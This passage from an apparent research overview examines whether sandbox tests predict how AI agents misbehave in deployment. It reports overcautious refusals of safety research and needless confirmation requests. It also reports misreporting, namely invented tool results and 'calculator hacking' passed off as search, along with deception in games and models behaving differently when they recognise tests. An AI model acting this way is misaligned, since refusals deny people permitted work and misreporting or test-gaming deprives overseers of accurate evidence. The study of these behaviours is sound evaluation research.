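These figures depend heavily on the definition of deception. Casey and colleagues count an informed agent as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others, which includes staying silent. In 69% of its runs, Grok 4.6 was silent or endorsed a plan that sent another agent to the death room. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs. Very few runs were categorised as false statements about a room's safety or what the agent knew, although runs in other categories could also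 contain such statements. A developer who counts only explicit lies could not use the 73% figure.

Casey and colleagues then tested two changes to the setting, each made with one sentence in the prompt. When they told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception collapsed in six of the eight models. When they instead told the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal, only one model's behaviour changed. The baseline rate therefore measures how often a model deceives when the other agents do not know that anyone has inside information. That condition might hold in some conversations between agents in a company and not in others. Casey and colleagues offer the game as a testbed for measuring deception and comparing ways to reduce it, and neither use requires the rates to match those in deployment.

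*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why beliefs might matter more than penalties. It models an agent that learns from the results of its own actions but can represent only some descriptions of the world. The agent adopts whichever of those descriptions best fits the evidence, then chooses the best action under that description. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics, if it produces evidence that leads the agent to choose it again.

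An invented example shows how such an agent can become stuck. Honesty always earns 1 point. Deception earns 3 if nobody notices and loses 5 if someone does, so it is worth

3(1 − p) − 5p = 3 − 8p,

where p is the chance of detection. Suppose p is really 50%, so that deception is worth −1, but the agent can represent only 5% and 20%. After being caught half the time, it adopts 20% as the closer fit. It then values deception at 1.4 points and continues to deceive. Raising the true chance of detection to 90% would change nothing. If the agent could also represent 50%, it would learn to be honest.

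Xu and colleagues report experiments on six model families in which safe behaviour occurred only in narrow regions of the possible rewards. The experiments map where behaviour changes as rewards vary, but do not estimate a deployment rate. Abrupt boundaries would make it harder to transfer estimates to deployment, because a smooth curve fitted on one side could badly mispredict choices on the other. The equilibrium theory assumes an agent that keeps learning from its actions. For a deployed model with fixed weights, it applies only to what the model learns within a session or from memory carried over between sessions.

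### A fixed playbook in new conditions

Developers also reuse parts of an agent that worked in an earlier setting. In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) studied playbooks, which are written instructions on what to check first, which tools to prefer and how to recover from errors. A stronger model wrote each playbook from records of earlier runs. The researchers then added the unchanged text to the prompts of other agents, or of the same agent in different conditions.

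One test applied a playbook written from web-search runs with a context limit of 32,000 tokens (units of text) to runs with a limit of 128,000. At the original limit, the playbook had raised first-attempt success by 4 to 8 percentage points, while success within three attempts was flat or slightly lower. At the longer limit, first-attempt success rose by 0 to 6 points, but success within three attempts fell by 6 to 16 points.

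The agent's conduct changed more than its first-attempt success suggests. These are the figures for one model, Qwen3-32B, at the longer limit:

| Measure | Without playbook | With playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per run | 5.9 | 15.7 |
| Tool calls per run | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Runs that repeated an identical query | 17.3% | 39.3% |
| Runs that submitted an answer within ten tool calls | 78% | 30% |

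The corresponding changes at the original limit were smaller, and their intervals included zero. An evaluator who compared only first-attempt success could have concluded that the playbook transferred well, even though the agent was repeating searches and stopping much later. The researchers call this test exploratory because it relies on one main playbook and a small benchmark.

Small technical settings can also reverse a playbook's effect. On simulated household tasks, one playbook helped Qwen2.5-7B when the model always chose its most probable next token, but clearly harmed it at a temperature of 0.3, which makes the choices slightly random. In the latter case, the average run on one set of tasks lengthened from 32.8 to 42.4 steps.

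The largest test covered customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. Lin and colleagues compared 135 combinations of playbook, model and domain, and only one showed a significant change in success after Holm's correction. Many of the intervals were wide, so the other 134 combinations may also have had effects. On average, playbooks worked 1.7 points better in the domain they came from (95% interval 0.25 to 3.0). A developer would have to test each new combination, and rewriting the playbook for the new setting may not help. In the web-search test, a version written from the longer-limit runs increased tool calls even further, to 36.1 per run.

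### Laboratory games and field behaviour

Economists have faced a similar problem with people. In the dictator game, a participant divides a sum of money with a stranger, and many give some away although they could keep it all. From such choices, researchers estimate social preferences, such as how much a person values fairness or someone else's income. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, questioned whether those estimates apply outside the laboratory. They wrote a person's utility as

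U = M(action, stakes, norms, scrutiny) + W(action, stakes),

where W is the value of the money and M is the moral cost or benefit of the action. Scrutiny is usually high in a laboratory, because participants know that a researcher is recording their choices. Someone with fixed preferences might therefore be generous there and selfish elsewhere.

In List's laboratory games, dealers in sports trading cards supplied better cards to buyers who offered more, even though they could have supplied poor ones. At a real card market, where dealers did not know they were in an experiment, those from out of town showed little sign of this. They had less reason than local dealers to protect their reputation with buyers.

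Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, had the same people play several games, face opportunities to help or donate in the field, and report their past social behaviour. Behaviour in the games poorly explained both the field behaviour and the past behaviour. This is discouraging for anyone who would use an agent's conduct in one game to measure its general honesty, though language models may differ from people in how consistently they behave.

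The economists could test whether individuals who gave more in the game also gave more in the field. Copies of one language model vary too little for that, so the nearest equivalent is to compare different models. An evaluator could rank the eight models in *Four Bridges* by deception rate and compare that ranking with their ranking in deployment. But with only eight models, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even a perfect match in rank would not give any model's deception rate in deployment.

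Changing the same condition in both settings would be more informative. A developer could tell the office agent in some sandbox runs and some real sessions that reviewers will read the log, then test whether this changes the odds of a violation by the same factor in both. None of the agent studies described here makes that comparison. Smolin and Wilder's results show that some coefficients remain useful across framings and domains within a test, which is a reason to try them in deployment. The coefficients could still differ in deployment, because every prediction in the study was of another answer to a researcher's prompt.

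## Experiments on agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is one reason a rate or coefficient could differ in deployment. Researchers have measured three things under that name, which people often confuse: whether a model can distinguish a test from real use, whether its output mentions this, and whether its behaviour changes as a result. Only a change in behaviour biases a sandbox estimate.

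Suppose an agent takes a share q_s of sandbox runs for tests, and a share q_d of deployment sessions. On one kind of task, its violation rate is r_test when it thinks it is in a test and r_real when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the settings, the deployment rate minus the sandbox rate is

(q_s − q_d) × (r_real − r_test).

Test recognition creates no difference between the sandbox and deployment rates if the agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or if it suspects a test equally often in both settings. The constructed office agent had a sandbox violation rate of 1.8% on uncompletable tasks. If it believed that 99% of sandbox runs and 5% of real sessions were tests, and its violation rate doubled when it thought a session was real, its deployment rate on these tasks would be about 3.5%.

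### How easily a model can tell

Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour by re-running the latest turn of real conversations. They also measured how recognisable these simulated deployments were as tests. They compared GPT-5.2 transcripts from production conversations, simulated deployments, and traditional evaluations, which ranged from maths exams and coding benchmarks to tests for scheming and reward hacking.

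They took three measurements. In the first, a separate call to GPT-5.2 classified a whole trajectory as production traffic or an evaluation. In the second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of its conduct rather than its ability. In the third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process.

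| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the trajectory an evaluation | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment evaluations only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector relied largely on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in production mostly involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

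In capability evaluations, such as the maths exams, the monitor found no mention of an alignment evaluation, although the detector classified nearly all of these trajectories as tests. The lack of a mention in a model's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model could not recognise the test. The detector was asked directly about a finished trajectory, so its result shows that the clues were present, but not that the agent noticed them while it was working.

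The production rate for voiced awareness is so low that it depends on the choice of monitor. One figure is 0.018% (18 per 100,000), but the rate for GPT-5.2 was 10.3 per 100,000 with another grader in the same paper. With that grader, GPT-5.4's production rate was 2.2 per 100,000, close to the 2.7 forecast by the simulation. The drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 concerns only what the models wrote in their reasoning, so GPT-5.4 may be just as good at recognising tests.

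On all three measures, the rate in simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. A hypothetical agent might misbehave at a fixed rate in trajectories that the detector would label as real, and never in others. At most 1.1% of its runs in a traditional evaluation would be labelled real, compared with 94.6% in production, so its misbehaviour rate would be at least 86 times as high in deployment as in the sandbox. In a simulated deployment, at most 14% of its runs would be labelled as tests, so its misbehaviour rate in deployment would be at most 1.1 times the simulated rate. A more capable agent might recognise tests from clues that this detector missed.

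None of these figures shows whether GPT-5.2 behaved differently because it recognised a test. The closest evidence comes from monitors that judged how much each mention of testing or oversight influenced the model's decisions. They found such influence more often in alignment evaluations than in simulated deployments. But these judgements depend on the model's written reasoning, which may not show what caused a decision.

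Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, as in the *SayDo* robot benchmark, may overstate how much suspicion changes behaviour. The situations that make a model suspicious may also be the most obviously dangerous ones, in which it would have been careful anyway.

### Separating the task from the environment

An agent might suspect a test because of what someone asks it to do, or because the user and tools seem fake. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wanted to know whether models acting as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research.

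Souly and colleagues built their sandbox on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model tests another by playing the user and inventing the tools' responses. By default, the testing model often invented suspiciously convenient tools or gave obviously fake responses, so the researchers added a fixed set of tools and a detailed system prompt that imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

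For a deployment baseline, they used logs of the institute's own work with Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each real session, and the researchers then ran those tasks again in the sandbox. This gave them three sets of data:

| Data | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of real sessions | Ordinary | Real |
| Re-run tasks | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage scenarios | High-stakes safety research | Simulated |

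The top two rows differ mainly in environment, and the bottom two mainly in task. Three Claude models then read pairs of trajectories and chose the one more likely to come from an evaluation. When the pair was a real session and a re-run task, most of the models did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, and often explained their choice by saying that the work was sensitive and high-stakes.

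Souly and colleagues conclude that their sandbox has mostly removed environment-driven awareness for these models. There are two reasons for some caution. An accuracy well below 50% would also indicate a recognisable difference, because the model would be consistently choosing the wrong trajectory. The institute's staff also build evaluations professionally, so their real sessions may look more like tests than most customers' sessions do.

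Task-driven awareness remains, but it may bias an estimate less. If a request to retrain a model's values would seem like a test in deployment too, then q_s and q_d are equal for that request, and the formula gives no bias. This argument holds only within one kind of task, which is another reason to compare rates separately for each kind. The study also lacked data on high-stakes tasks in a real environment, which would be needed to show that suspicion is equally common there. q_s and q_d could also become unequal if AI companies began to give agents such work routinely, because later models might learn that these requests are usually real.

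In the sabotage scenarios, models often mentioned unprompted that they might be in a test. Averaged over all scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's rate was zero, but this figure is not comparable because the researchers had no access to its reasoning. Models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as if the work were real, so mentioning a test did not mean they believed they were in one.

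Petri complicates these rates because the model playing the user can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, and it often does so when the model under test voices suspicion or refuses. The last version of a conversation therefore contains less voiced awareness than a typical one. A misbehaviour rate from last versions alone would apply to runs selected for showing little suspicion, though the model may still have suspected a test without saying so. Souly and colleagues report separate results for the last version, any version, and the average over all versions.

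Souly and colleagues confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. An automated grader flagged some runs, but the researchers reviewed a subset of these by hand and judged them all false alarms. The results therefore can't show whether models commit sabotage more or less often when they suspect a test. The researchers also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, or after some other trigger.

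The study did find one behaviour both in the sandbox and outside it. In the sandbox, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning. Sonnet 4.5 refused in a similar way twice during the institute's real work, once when a researcher wanted help formatting text describing these scenarios. These two anecdotes don't show how often such refusals happen in real use.

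### Suppressing the recognition of tests

To learn whether recognising a test makes an agent behave well, a researcher has to change whether the agent recognises the test without changing the task. Developers can attempt this because they have access to a model's internal activity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's testing before release, describes one such experiment.

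The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other real use. Subtracting one recording from the other gives a direction in that activity associated with being tested. They built four such directions from different prompts and suppressed them while the model went through its usual safety tests. As controls, they suppressed directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

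In automated audits, which probe for many kinds of misconduct, suppressing one of the four directions, the contrast between "undergoing testing" and "having a conversation", reduced voiced awareness of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts increased most, while self-preservation and unprompted deception of users increased less. The overall rate of misaligned behaviour rose above that of the unmodified Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

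More specific tests showed almost no change. Misbehaviour stayed near zero under every condition in three agentic scenarios that gave the model opportunities to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail. Sycophancy and cooperation with instructions to mislead a user also stayed near zero throughout. Scores on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly, so the experiment gave no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming on them.

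These null results are less reassuring because suppression did not fully remove the model's recognition of the test. In the blackmail scenario, suppression nearly eliminated voiced awareness. Anthropic then looked for unvoiced awareness with an activation oracle, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description. By this measure, the unmodified model almost always recognised the test. Suppression substantially lowered that rate but left it fairly high.

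That measure could overstate awareness. The researchers applied the oracle to 50 random points in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. If each point had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of transcripts from an unaware model would count as aware. At 5%, 92% would. The reduction under suppression is therefore easier to interpret than the level of awareness that remained.

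### Why suppression gives only a rough deployment rate

The misbehaviour rate under suppression looks like an estimate of r_real, but it equals r_real only if suppression removes all recognition and changes nothing else. An invented example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose an agent takes 95% of sandbox runs for tests and cooperates with 2% of malicious requests. Suppression lowers recognition to 50% and raises cooperation to 3%. If the whole rise came from the loss of recognition, then

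r_real − r_test = 1 / 0.45 ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

If the agent took only 5% of malicious requests in deployment for tests, it would then cooperate with about 4% of all malicious requests. Someone who used the suppressed rate as the deployment estimate would report 3%. Measuring voiced awareness could not reveal this error, because voiced awareness can fall almost to zero while unvoiced awareness remains.

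Suppression can also make the estimate too high. As Anthropic points out, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises attempted misuse. A contrived story from a stranger who wants something dangerous is suspicious whether the stranger is an evaluator or a criminal. If the model uses the same internal representation to recognise both, suppressing it would also make the model worse at recognising criminals during the test, but not in deployment.

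| Share of the rise due to weaker recognition of misuse | Estimated cooperation in deployment |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Half | 3% |
| All | 2% |

The control directions show what happens when researchers disturb the model in ways unrelated to either testing or misuse, so they cannot settle which row applies. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, that the misuse explanation should not be very difficult to test. One way would be to measure the same internal representation during real malicious requests in deployment. If it were as active there as in the sandbox, the model would be equally suspicious in both settings, and the unsuppressed rate would be the better forecast.

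The strength of the suppression is another problem. The researchers used roughly the greatest strength that kept unusual or broken outputs negligible, which may not reduce the model's suspicion to the level that real users would arouse. Even if it did, the measured rate would reflect the audit's mix of situations and would still need reweighting to match deployment.

### Results for other Claude models

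The same kind of experiment has given broadly similar results on other models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 became increasingly aware of evaluations during the later stages of training, and that suppressing this awareness sometimes increased misaligned responses.

*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful system prompts when its evaluation awareness was suppressed, but that suppression had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression, misaligned behaviour stayed below the level of the unmodified Opus 4.6. Across six conditions, higher awareness tended to go with more misaligned behaviour. If the loss of awareness were the only cause of the misbehaviour, higher awareness should go with less of it. Six conditions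 are too few to establish a pattern, but this is another sign that suppression may affect behaviour in ways other than reducing awareness.

Researchers also disagree about whether models' awareness of being tested is rising. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that Anthropic found more voiced awareness in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos, while data from Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates awareness, partly because monitors that read a model's reasoning miss anything it does not write down. Most of the models that graded Opus 4.8 also came from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

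Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models, and that it does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, including robustness to misuse. The improvement may be real, but the model could also score better because it is more alert to tests. These two results alone cannot separate the two explanations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the same rating for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, but regards such assessments as informal judgements made after collecting a lot of data. These ratings do not give developers the misbehaviour rate they would need for a forecast.

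Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards that it applies in production, a difference that correcting for awareness would not remove. In these tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model that Anthropic evaluated. Because the safeguards were absent, this refusal rate is not an estimate of how often malicious requests succeed in deployment.

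## Forecasts checked against what happened after release

A developer can test how well a sandbox predicts deployment by recording the expected rate of each behaviour before release and measuring the actual rate afterwards. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with a method they call deployment simulation, and published its failures along with its successes.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

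1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of behaviours to track.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each behaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
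5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

The sample comes from ordinary use, so the forecast needs no reweighting as long as people use the new model much as they used the old one. The method simulates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool call. They left out business customers, requests from outside software that calls the models directly, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and conversations with file attachments. The main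 results are therefore about consumer chat, not agents doing long tasks.

### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know which behaviours will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The prompts cover nine types of disallowed content, so three changes of model give 27 comparisons.

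In 13 of these comparisons, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). When the change was smaller, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9.

Part of the difference between 92% and 54% comes from the extremism results. None of the models produced extremist content in response to the Challenging Prompts, so the three extremism cases were ties with no predicted direction, and Williams and colleagues counted them as errors. With extremism excluded, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7.

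Predicting the direction of a change is also easier than predicting a rate. The method compares the simulated rates of the old and new models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the simulated rate of harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The predicted direction was correct, although the simulated rate for GPT-5.1 was far too low.

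### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and real rates across 60 forecasts covering 20 behaviours in three models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any forecast that correctly separates common behaviours from rare ones will have a high correlation. The published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. Both forecasts have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

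The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
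| Stating as fact what the model's own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that invented tool results would triple, an increase that a developer relying on the old rate would have missed. But for the behaviours in the bottom three rows, it predicted a decrease from the old rate, and the real rate rose.

The simulation did not beat the old rates overall in the test Williams and colleagues had registered (p = 0.66). If chance alone determined which method did better on each behaviour, the simulation would look at least this good 66% of the time. A few common behaviours dominated the score. The forecast was 3.5 times too low for extremism and 2.5 times too low for fabricated facts, but the error on fabricated facts counted about 40 times as much. The simulation's gain on invented tool results almost cancelled its loss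 on fabricated facts, so the result depended largely on calculator hacking.

Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave a closer forecast than the old rate in 8 of 11 cases. Among the rest, it was closer in 3 of 9. The first result is biased towards the simulation because it includes only behaviours for which the old rate was a poor forecast. A developer also can't know before release which behaviours will change that much. The comparison with Challenging Prompts is fairer in this respect, and the simulation gave the better forecast there for 6 of the 9 types of disallowed content.

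### When the forecasts were fixed

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against the old rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
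|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors in both comparisons | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts registered before release did not significantly beat either alternative. The GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts had been copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like worse forecasts than they were. The simulation had appeared to beat the old rates, but it did worse than them once this number was corrected. Because the researchers found this and other errors after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the final result against Challenging Prompts as confirmatory.

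### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because conversations change after release or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. This gives

forecast / real rate = (simulated on old conversations / simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations / real rate).

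The first ratio isolates the change in conversations, and the second isolates the environment. They correspond roughly to the context-mix and behaviour parts of the earlier formula for splitting the gap and, like those parts, can offset each other. The first ratio measures more than a change in what users ask, because the old conversations also contain the old model's replies.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

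A developer can measure the environment error before release by simulating the current model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rate with the real one. The developer could then correct the new model's forecast by multiplying the current model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the current model's. For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6, or about 54 per 100,000, which is much closer to the new model's real rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. Across the nine types of disallowed content, however, the correction would have reduced the geometric mean error only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4. The correction assumes that the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally.

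### New and rare behaviours

The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has thought to track. GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search of simulated replies would have detected this behaviour before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one relatively common behaviour and they ran the search retrospectively.

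For GPT-5.4, researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new type of misbehaviour. They concluded that any new type probably occurred in less than about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than 10 would be 0.5%. The conclusion also depends on their assumption that the search catches every behaviour with 10 or more cases.

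OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A developer could oversample risky conversations and reweight the results, but old conversations may contain nothing that triggers a failure involving a new tool.

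### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent's environment is harder to reproduce than a chatbot's. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4.

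To measure realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model that wrote the responses four kinds of help:

- the record of the original run
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of earlier tool calls and their responses
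- read-only access to network services

With all four, the judge chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original record helps partly because it includes temporary faults, and unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

However, the judge could be missing differences that affect how an agent behaves. A more relevant check compares how often GPT-5.4 misbehaves in simulated and real coding tasks. OpenAI reports that the rates were similar, just about within the error bars. But this check is easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour. When GPT-5.4 repeats a call from the original run, the simulator can return the recorded result, whereas a new model may make different calls, for which the simulator has to make up results.

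The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so for coding agents they have tested how realistic the simulation is but not how accurate its forecasts are.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. It was collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older models. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for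 guessing.

Outsiders usually cannot read a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the increase was not statistically significant. An outside evaluator might therefore be able to tell whether a behaviour is closer to 10 or 100 cases per 100,000, but could not reliably detect a rise of 50%. WildChat consists of conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT, so it may work less well for other companies' models. It has also not been validated for agents.

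### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish results from this kind of simulation. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce each type of unsafe content, based on conversations with GPT-5.4. These estimates exclude the product's other safeguards, so OpenAI expects lower rates in actual use. This makes the forecast harder to check, because a lower rate after release could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the forecast was too high. The developer would have to grade the model's replies before the safeguards act in order to tell which.

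For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Errors that affect both models equally cancel in this comparison, as they do in the forecasts of direction, but the comparison does not predict how often Astra will misbehave. OpenAI also monitors Astra's tool use in external deployment for misaligned behaviour, which could provide the data to score such a forecast. OpenAI added in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

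Nubank, a digital bank, uses simulation more modestly, to screen customer-service agents before they serve customers. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), its developers test agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations, each of which takes less than ten minutes. The agent has the same tool definitions as in the live product, but tools that would change a customer's records return invented responses. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank bases its deployment decisions on results with real customers and does not expect the simulation to reproduce production perfectly.

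### Simulated passes checked with a camera

While Williams and colleagues compared rates over many conversations, *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked whether individual passes in a simulator held up in a real home. The researchers sent the same commands to simulated and real lights and used a camera to record what the real ones did. Before each session, they tested whether the camera could distinguish on from off, and they discarded sessions in which it couldn't.

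The simulator passed all 240 light trials. Whether the real lights also passed depended on what the researchers checked:

| Check on the real lights | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| The change had taken effect when the software reported completion | 240 |
| The software reported the correct state at the chosen moment | 20 |
| The light had visibly changed at the chosen moment | 42 |
| The light eventually settled in the correct state | 0 |

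The 42 visible failures were brief. In checks made up to a quarter of a second after the command, they occurred only when the agent was switching a light off and the camera still showed it on. The failure rate is therefore 17.5% or zero, depending on when the light is checked. Zhan and colleagues found the same pattern in 32 trials of an agent that chose its own actions, with 12 visible failures and none in the settled state.

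They then tried to predict which passes would fail. They used the earlier trials to build a risk profile, a table of failure rates by type of check, direction of change and chain of devices. They finalised the table before testing it on a chain they had never measured physically, in which a door sensor switches on a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real control software with virtual devices. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome, so lower is better.

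| Basis of the forecast | Brier score, first 3 sessions | Brier score, next 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting every pass, with a 1% risk of failure | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Failure rates by chain and time of check | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Past delays of each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |

The risk profile gave better forecasts than failure rates by chain and time in all 11 sessions. But in 7 of the last 8 sessions, when curtains kept the lighting steady, a simple record of each device's delays did better than the profile. Six of those 8 sessions had identical outcomes, so they provide less evidence than 8 independent sessions would. Still, trusting the pass produced the worst forecasts in both groups of sessions.

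A second simulator did not help, because it gave the same result as the first on every case that both could evaluate. Its clock advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not evaluate checks at 0.05 seconds. Requiring a case to pass in both simulators lowered the share of visible failures from 18.8% to 17.5%, but only because this excluded a quarter of the cases. Two sandboxes that make the same simplifications can give the same results without providing independent evidence.

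The failure rates are also specific to one home. In an office and a second home, Zhan and colleagues found no failures of reported or settled state in 200 trials, because the control software there waits for a device to confirm a change before reporting it. The cameras in both places were too slow to detect visible failures lasting less than a second.

### Tasks taken from production

Another way to narrow the gap is to build the test from work that companies need done. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 94 tasks from seven companies, such as screening job applicants, choosing components within a budget and scheduling visits in clinical trials. It keeps the vague instructions and unstated requirements that research benchmarks usually remove. The best of 14 combinations of model and agent product, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100.

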